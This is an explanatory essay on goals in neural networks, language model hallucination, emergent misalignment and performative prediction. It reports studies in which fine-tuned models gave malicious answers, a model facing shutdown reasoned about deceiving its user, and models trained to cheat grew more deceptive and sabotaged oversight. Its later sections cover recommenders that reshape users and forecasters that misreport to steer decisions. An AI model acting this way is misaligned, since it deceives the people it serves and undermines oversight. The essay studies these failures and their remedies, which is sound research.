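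The other kind of evidence comes from changing the network's internal workings. To be evidence of a goal, a change has to make the network pursue a different outcome about as competently as it pursued the first. Making it play badly is not enough, since damage to almost any important part will do that. Most of the interventions by Jenner and colleagues made the right move less likely, which is good evidence of look-ahead but not of a goal. Cruz's experiments came closer by switching the network from one good line to another, and Sandmann and colleagues changed a preference, which improved the network's play on the puzzles. In all of these cases, the best moves were still the ones that win, so the experiments did not show the network pursuing a different outcome.

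A more demanding experiment would look for the chess network's internal representation of winning and reverse it. If the network then played random bad moves, the researchers would only have broken it. If it instead gave up pieces in sequences that forced its opponent to deliver checkmate, they would have good evidence that its look-ahead served a goal and that they had found where the network represents that goal. A controller of Demski's kind may not represent a goal anywhere, in which case researchers would have to rely on its behaviour.

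Researchers can learn very little by applying either test to the pneumonia network, because it produces one number per X-ray and has no route they could block. A hospital could connect it to a program that orders further scans until the diagnosis is certain. Researchers could then cancel a scan and see whether the program orders a different one, but any goal they found this way would belong to the combined system, and most of it would be in the program that orders the scans.

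## Language models: predicting and imitating text

Language models are the largest systems trained by supervised learning. In the first stage, called pretraining, a network learns to predict each token from the ones before it in a huge collection of books, articles, code and conversations. The target is whatever somebody wrote, which may be neither true nor helpful.

Suppose 1,000 web pages mention the year a bridge opened, and 700 of them copy the same mistake. The network gets its lowest cross-entropy loss on these pages by giving the wrong year a probability of 0.7. More pages from the same sources would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

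### A simulator of many writers

A network that has only been pretrained is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. *Preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* gives the example of GPT-3, an early base model that sorted a list of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function in an online tutorial, because a correctly sorted list usually comes next in such a tutorial.

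Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* retells a story about someone who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a good one. The network could evidently have produced the good answer the first time, but a poor answer was a more likely continuation of the first prompt.

The writer Janus calls a model like GPT a simulator. Much as physics determines how events unfold, GPT predicts how a text would continue, given the conventions of its genre. A character in the text may have beliefs and aims, but a different prompt produces a different character. This view follows fairly directly from the training objective, since a model that fully minimised its training loss would reproduce the whole distribution of texts, including those by foolish or dishonest people.

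### Learning from chosen answers

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers collect prompts with example answers and continue training on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They keep the next-token loss from pretraining but apply it only to the answers. The target changes from what anybody wrote to what a chosen writer wrote, and that writer is often another language model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching the network to simulate many characters, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

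Current systems then go through reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and receives a reward based on people's preferences, another model's judgement or a check such as whether a program passes its tests. The model has no example answer to imitate, so supervised learning is only part of how these systems are trained.

### Why a good predictor makes false statements

In May 2025 researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would cause them even if every sentence in the training text were true.

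Their argument compares producing statements with classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the true training text and half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible falsehoods. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods. Let $m$ be the share of statements that this rule misclassifies, $V$ the set of valid statements, and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model produces a falsehood when it writes freely. Then

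$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between how often true text passes and how often the model's own output passes.

The proof starts from the fact that every falsehood that passes has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of falsehoods that pass is therefore at most the model's total probability of producing a falsehood that passes. The share of true text that fails is at most $\delta$ more than the model's probability of producing something that fails. Output that fails is either one of the remaining falsehoods or a valid statement with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the probabilities of those valid statements add up to at most $|V|/|E|$. The two shares therefore add up to at most $\text{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$. Their sum is $2m$ because falsehoods and true text each make up half the test.

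Cross-entropy training tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave too little or too much probability to the statements that pass, scaling all their probabilities up or down to correct this would lower the loss.

Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.5%. The paper proves a more specific bound for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound uses the share of facts that appear once to estimate how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower the bound to about 18%, minus $\delta$. Kalai and Santosh Vempala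 had proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

The bound applies only to models that predict text well, so hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. A perfect predictor trained on true text wouldn't hallucinate either, though it would need an impossible amount of data. For arbitrary facts, the false statements come from learning from a finite sample. The errors about the bridge have a different cause and would remain even with unlimited data.

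Other hallucinations come from a model's limitations. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it received the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Training after pretraining removes some false statements, such as common misconceptions, but it can also add others. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. They think many hallucinations persist because of how people grade language models.

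Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing then has an expected score of 0.6, and abstaining has a score of 0. Guessing would be better even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the expected score of a guess is

$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 3=-0.6$$

and the model should abstain. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. A penalty of 3 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 75%, although the paper misprints it as 2 in one place.

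Penalising wrong answers can easily reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while another answers the same 70 correctly and guesses the rest, getting 6 right. Ordinary grading gives them 70 and 76, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, they score 70 and 4.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while competing on the main benchmarks. If the threshold is stated, one model can also be best at every threshold, by abstaining whenever its confidence is too low.

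The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows the best strategy for taking a test. It explains how models behave only if developers train and select them to do well on such tests, which the paper argues but does not test experimentally. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but adds other causes, including reinforcement learning that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If the reward favours confidence, changing the benchmarks may not be enough. A single penalty also treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but think penalties based on real harm would be impractical because they depend on the application.

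To abstain at the right times, a model also needs a usable measure of confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and they note that later training can worsen this calibration. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log probability of an answer's tokens as its measure. A correct answer had a higher value than an incorrect one in 73% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model. The researchers then fine-tuned models to say "I'm not sure" where this value was low, and report that the method was competitive with one that used labels of which answers were correct. It will still miss errors that a model makes confidently. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the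 prompt, which users can do without any change to benchmarks.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A low loss on example answers is weak evidence of how a model will respond to other kinds of question. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an extreme case. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for simple code, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. None of the answers mentioned the flaw.

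The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. The model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. It also praised the Nazis and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original model almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing which ones produced interesting answers, so 5.9% is the better estimate.

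In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) described three controls. In the first, models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not show the effect. In the second, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and models fine-tuned on the insecure answers did not show the effect on the standard questions. The third was a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, as the latter still refused most of them. The second control is the most informative because only the requests changed and the target answers were identical, so imitating flawed code was not enough to cause the effect.

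### Why the effect spreads

Evans's explanation is that training can lower the loss by making the assistant more malicious in general, and no example in the data counteracts this. An honest assistant would rarely slip a flaw into someone's code, so the training examples are more probable for a malicious one.

To use made-up numbers, suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is honest and 1% that it is malicious, and that an honest assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%. By Bayes' theorem, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%, and two raise it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code and both characters would supply it equally often, the probability stays at 1%. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how the same answers could affect the model differently depending on whether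 the user asked for insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal numbers into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models, searched a million web documents for their origins, and found stories about villains and domination.

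In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal numbers to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness in the best layers. Models that were instead instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

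This is good evidence against a complete change of character, which should affect near and distant prompts alike, but weaker evidence against a partial change that depends on context. Evans had already noted that misalignment was stronger when a question resembled the training data, and the experiments with features show that something like a character can control the answers.

Another explanation, given in the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Evans's group found it in base models and Wang's group found it in a GPT-4o without safety training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a further proposal, that general misalignment is easier to learn because it needs smaller weight changes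 than misalignment confined to code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, as one would expect if the proposal is right.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of their twelve open models showed it consistently after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Other researchers have produced it in much smaller models with different data, such as bad medical advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out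 the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Changing the training

Stopping fine-tuning sooner often helps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model along the way and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, this copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

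Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. When models were trained on insecure code, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment on unrelated questions, and the models still learned to write insecure code.

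Kaczér and colleagues compared five changes to training. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The penalty prevented much of the misalignment, but also made it harder to learn harmless tasks that were very different from what the model already did. The best overall method mixed in ordinary examples that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one does. Training on these examples helps keep the assistant from becoming generally malicious, and Evans thought nothing in the original data did this.

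Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. But a good score on the usual questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added a cue from the training data to these questions, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
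|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Diluting the bad data mostly hid the problem, whereas training on benign chats afterwards removed nearly all of it. Some inoculated models gave misaligned answers when the prompt called them honest or truth-seeking, apparently because it had the same form as the inoculation prompt. The last row of the table also qualifies the original control, although GPT-4o trained on the same teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue.

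*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. In one comparison, this reduced misalignment outside the training domain from 0.41 to 0.17. Ordinary inoculation did about as well outside the domain and better within it. Comparing such figures across papers is risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

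### Whether imitation passes on human goals

Russell worries that a system trained to imitate people may acquire human goals. People write most texts because they want something, and a network that represents what the writer wants can predict the text better. For example, a tenant's letter to a landlord is easier to predict given that the tenant wants a lower rent. A good assistant would help the tenant get a lower rent. It would be much less welcome if it had learned to pursue money, status or survival for itself, even though these are ordinary human goals.

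The simulator view gives one reason to doubt that this happens. The training text contains letters from landlords as well as tenants, and a network that always pursued a lower rent would predict the landlords' letters badly. Pretraining therefore rewards the network for representing many people's goals, but not for adopting any one of them.

This reply is weaker for an assistant, because later training makes one character answer nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default", and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. The villains that Vetter and colleagues traced to web text suggest that an assistant can pick up unpleasant human traits too. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) discusses reports of models that deceive, threaten or blackmail, and its subtitle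 refers to "learned human interaction structures".

Even so, emergent misalignment is weak evidence that a model has goals. Most of the tests record answers to questions, and an answer about ruling the world is what a villain in a story would say. The misaligned models gave such answers only some of the time, and Evans described them to Quanta Magazine as "not coherent". A maze agent that gets around every obstacle to reach a red object is much better evidence of a goal.

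Evans described early work in which researchers told a fine-tuned reasoning model that they were going to shut it down. The model sometimes gave a command that might not have worked, and its written reasoning described deceiving the user. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main test for misalignment.

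Some people find the prospect of AI with human-like goals reassuring, because human goals also include kindness and fairness. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the optimists' view that systems built on imitation might keep such goals even as further training makes them far more capable. That depends partly on how much of a model's earlier character survives reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the starting point matters. When they rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

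## When predictions change what they predict

Training tries to lower the expected loss, which is an average over a distribution $P$ of inputs and outcomes, and the formula treats $P$ as given. This is reasonable for diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, because the network's output doesn't affect whether the patient already has the disease. But if the network forecasts whether the patient will die, doctors may read the forecast and change the treatment, so the outcome depends partly on the forecast. A network that fitted the old records perfectly can therefore become wrong as soon as people use it.

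*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change which roads drivers take. Engineers who overlook this influence see only that their data have drifted, and they usually retrain on newer records.

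### Stable and optimal predictors

Let $P_f$ be the distribution of cases that results when people act on the predictions of $f$. Perdomo and colleagues replace the expected loss with the performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_f}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Changing $f$ now changes both the predictions and the cases. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the cases it produces:

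$$f_S\in\arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{f_S}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Retraining doesn't change a stable predictor, but it may replace an optimal one. This happens when another predictor fits the current data better, even though the data would change once people used that predictor.

Suppose 20% of a group of patients die when doctors treat them fully, but doctors do less for patients who look hopeless. If the predicted risk is $p$, the true risk is

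$$r(p)=0.2+0.5p$$

The hospital trains its first model on records from before any model existed, so the model predicts a 0.2 risk of death. Once doctors use it, 30% of the patients die. The engineers see that the model underestimates the risk and retrain it.

| Version | Predicted risk | Risk once doctors use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.388 |
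| After many more | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Each round halves the distance to 0.4. At 0.4 the forecast is exactly right, and any test on new patients would confirm it, but twice as many patients die as before the hospital had a model.

The performatively optimal forecast is instead $p=0$, that nobody will die, because the expected squared error, $r(1-p)^2+(1-r)p^2$, simplifies to $0.2+0.1p$ for this group. This forecast is false, since 20% still die, but it happens to be the best one for the patients. For a sicker group with $r(p)=0.3+0.5p$, the error is $0.3-0.1p$. The stable forecast is 0.6, but the lowest error comes from predicting certain death, which raises the true risk to 0.8. Minimising squared error favours outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not they are good. Log loss has the same effect less drastically, with optimal forecasts of about 0.18 and 0.82 for the two groups, where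 the true risks are 0.29 and 0.71.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data are not too sensitive to the predictor. For a single forecast scored by squared error, the last condition means that changing the forecast must change the true risk by a smaller amount, and in the example the risk changes by half as much. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. If doctors gave a treatment that always worked to everyone with a forecast of at least 0.5, and everyone else died, the retrained forecast would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The proof doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in their weights.

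There may also be several stable forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if a run seems likely, and the true probability is

$$r(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. If the newspaper keeps retraining its model, the forecast falls towards 10% when it starts slightly below 60% and rises towards 90% when it starts slightly above. A small error in the first model could therefore decide whether the bank survives, and the forecasts would still pass every later accuracy check.

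Other researchers have extended these results to language models, whose output ends up in later training text. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Perdomo's paper, reports that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also includes stability results for retrained language models and cites work in which repeated training on generated text caused models to degenerate.

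### Accurate medical models that harm patients

Even without retraining, a model can harm patients while a standard measure of its performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical but medically realistic example. A centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they needed it most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

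As a made-up example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. If the centre adopts the model and withholds radiotherapy from the second group, only 20 of that group survive. The AUC here is the chance that a survivor had a better forecast than a patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though twenty more patients die.

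The general result covers a model with one yes-or-no feature. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the centre treats those with good forecasts and the treatment never makes survival less likely, the AUC cannot fall. If the centre used to treat everyone, patients who benefited from the treatment but no longer receive it do worse. Both conclusions hold however accurate the model was on the old records. Under these assumptions, interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

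| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treat patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Treat patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, for example, a successful treatment brings the high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

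A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, would show that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But a model that helped patients would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining can remove the miscalibration and so hide the model's influence. The final model in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated on current patients, and only a comparison with the original records would show that the risk used to be 0.2.

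These results come from proofs and simulations, so they do not show how often real models harm patients. In the simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants from ECMO because few survive, nobody will notice when better machines could save them.

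A prediction can obstruct learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* covers cases where the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks like evidence that treatment was futile, but the record would look the same if treatment could have saved the patient.

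Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and others cannot, and researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise US and European regulators' guidance for focusing mostly on monitoring predictive performance.

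### Whether recommendation systems learn to change their users

Nobody at the hospital gains if the model makes patients sicker, but Stuart Russell is concerned about systems that can better meet their objective by changing people. He claims that social media algorithms that choose posts to maximise long-term clicks learn to make users more predictable, instead of merely learning what they like. In *If We Succeed*, Russell writes more cautiously that a machine may gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

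Whether training encourages this depends on which outcomes are rewarded. Suppose a user clicks on a balanced news story 50% of the time and on a partisan one 40% of the time, but showing a partisan story today raises the chance of a click on another one tomorrow to 70%. A network trained on fixed records of single recommendations learns the 50% and 40% rates. A program that uses the network to pick the story most likely to get the next click will show balanced stories on both days, for an average of 1.0 clicks. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for the two-day total can average 1.1 clicks by showing partisan stories on both days, so training favours that policy even if the system has no representation of the user's politics or of manipulation.

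Supervised learning can have this problem too. A network trained to predict the number of clicks over the two days after a recommendation could learn from old records that partisan stories lead to more clicks. A program that ranked stories by those predictions would then show partisan stories. The risk depends on whether the target or reward includes later behaviour that the recommendation can affect.

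A system that predicts only the next click can still change its users. If it shows more football to people who click on football, they may become more interested in football and less in other things, and the next round of training will reinforce the pattern. But training does not reward the system for changing users, so it does not push the system towards recommendations that cause larger changes. The hospital's retraining similarly doubled the death rate, although nothing in the process aimed at that.

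A user can also become more predictable without clicking more, so predictability benefits a system rewarded for clicks only insofar as it helps the system find something the user will click on. Russell's conclusion follows more directly for a system rewarded for the accuracy of its later predictions, because that system could improve its score by narrowing a user's tastes even if the user clicked less.

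The clearest experimental support for the claim comes from a simulation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward of each action, on a simplified media recommendation problem. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences, which shows that a common algorithm can learn this strategy without anyone programming it. The result is weak evidence about real platforms because the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change.

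Data from a real platform are hard to interpret. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that if clicks become easier to predict, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have changed their behaviour in ways that raise its score. Clicks also depend on what the system offers, so they only partly reflect what people prefer. Rising accuracy is therefore not evidence of manipulation, though manipulation may still be happening undetected. Russell's claim is well supported as a risk for systems rewarded for later behaviour, but a simulation cannot show that existing platforms behave this way.

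### When a predictor gains from its influence

Gradient descent on fixed records doesn't reward a predictor for influencing outcomes, because changing the weights doesn't change the recorded labels. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could still come to exploit its influence. It might have learned to search for predictions with high expected scores, like the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A predictor trained only on historical data might generalise differently once it can tell that its forecasts affect events. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient descent, or select among finished predictors by how well they perform in use.

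This last kind of selection doesn't require advanced AI. Suppose a hospital tries three copies of a model on different wards, with patients from the sicker group, whose true risk is $0.3+0.5p$ when the model predicts $p$. The copies predict 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and their squared errors in use are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. The hospital keeps the copy that predicts 0.7 because its error is lowest, even though its patients' true risk is 0.65 and the copy that predicts 0.6 is exactly right. The hospital has rewarded pessimism without intending to, and without any of the copies having a goal.

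Hudson also tested small networks that predicted the results of eight actions available to a simulated decision maker. When the training gradient included the effect of the forecasts on the decision, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight. The decision maker's results stopped improving early. Removing that part of the gradient, which amounts to training on historical data, reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. The setting is artificial, but the experiment supports the distinction between training on fixed records and rewarding a system for results it can influence.

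### Scoring rules for influential predictions

A proper loss makes the true probability the best report, but only if the report cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where a forecast scores better than the only accurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

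With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best forecast arbitrarily accurate, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the penalties have to vary enormously. An error near a probability of two-thirds might be penalised millions of times as heavily as the same error near one-half, so a network trained with this rule might predict poorly around one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the two-outcome case and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

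Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections may lead to social distancing that prevents them, so in an extreme case no single forecast can be right. A pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be right whichever policy the government chooses. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the choice of policy, and no hidden factor affects both the policy and infections.

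However, a forecaster can now gain by steering the decision. Suppose treatment A gives a patient a 50% chance of survival and treatment B gives 25%. An honest forecast leads doctors to choose A, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A gives only 20%, doctors choose B. B's outcome is less uncertain, so the expected squared error falls to 0.19, which is a better score. The patient's chance of survival has halved, and nobody tests the false claim about A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of problem in general.

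They describe two remedies. The decision maker can pay the forecaster mainly according to how good the outcome is, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires a formula for how good each outcome is, so someone must again write down the purpose, which is difficult. The bonus must also be small enough that the forecaster doesn't gain overall by causing a worse decision. Alternatively, the decision maker can subtract an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the forecaster's loss. An honest forecaster then has an expected loss of zero for both A and B, and gains nothing by steering doctors to B. The estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each treatment included, and forecasts for treatments that nobody receives remain untested.

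Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. Steering the decision towards an easier case raises all the forecasters' scores equally, so none of them gains an advantage. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. To get honest forecasts for other actions too, the decision maker can sometimes choose those actions at random. Alternatively, the decision maker can choose an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This needs no randomness, but even slight errors in the forecasts can make the choice arbitrary. Tests so far have used only the artificial setting described above.

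Honesty also doesn't ensure a good result. A forecast of 0.4 was honest for the patients whose risk had doubled, and a newspaper could honestly forecast a bank run that then happens. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule that gives accurate forecasts the best scores can still favour one accurate forecast over another for reasons unrelated to what people want. Choosing each forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed, as repeated retraining does, avoids that preference, but the final forecast then depends on the starting point. The next step would be to design predictors that have no goals about outcomes.

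### Checks before and after deployment

Before deploying a model, a hospital can write down what doctors will do differently because of its forecasts, and whether that could affect the outcome it predicts. If it could, the hospital also needs to know how doctors treated the patients in the training data, because the model has learned the risk under that treatment. A model of the risk both with and without treatment is more useful for deciding whom to treat. Training one requires either large randomised trials or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

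A trial can then measure the model's influence. Suppose the first model predicts a risk of 0.2 for 2,000 patients, but only half of them have doctors who can see the forecast. If 300 patients die in that half and 200 in the other, the difference is probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 40 deaths. A real trial would need more patients than this example, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The result also applies only to the version tested. The second version would raise the risk to 0.35, so a retrained model can be less safe than the one it replaces.

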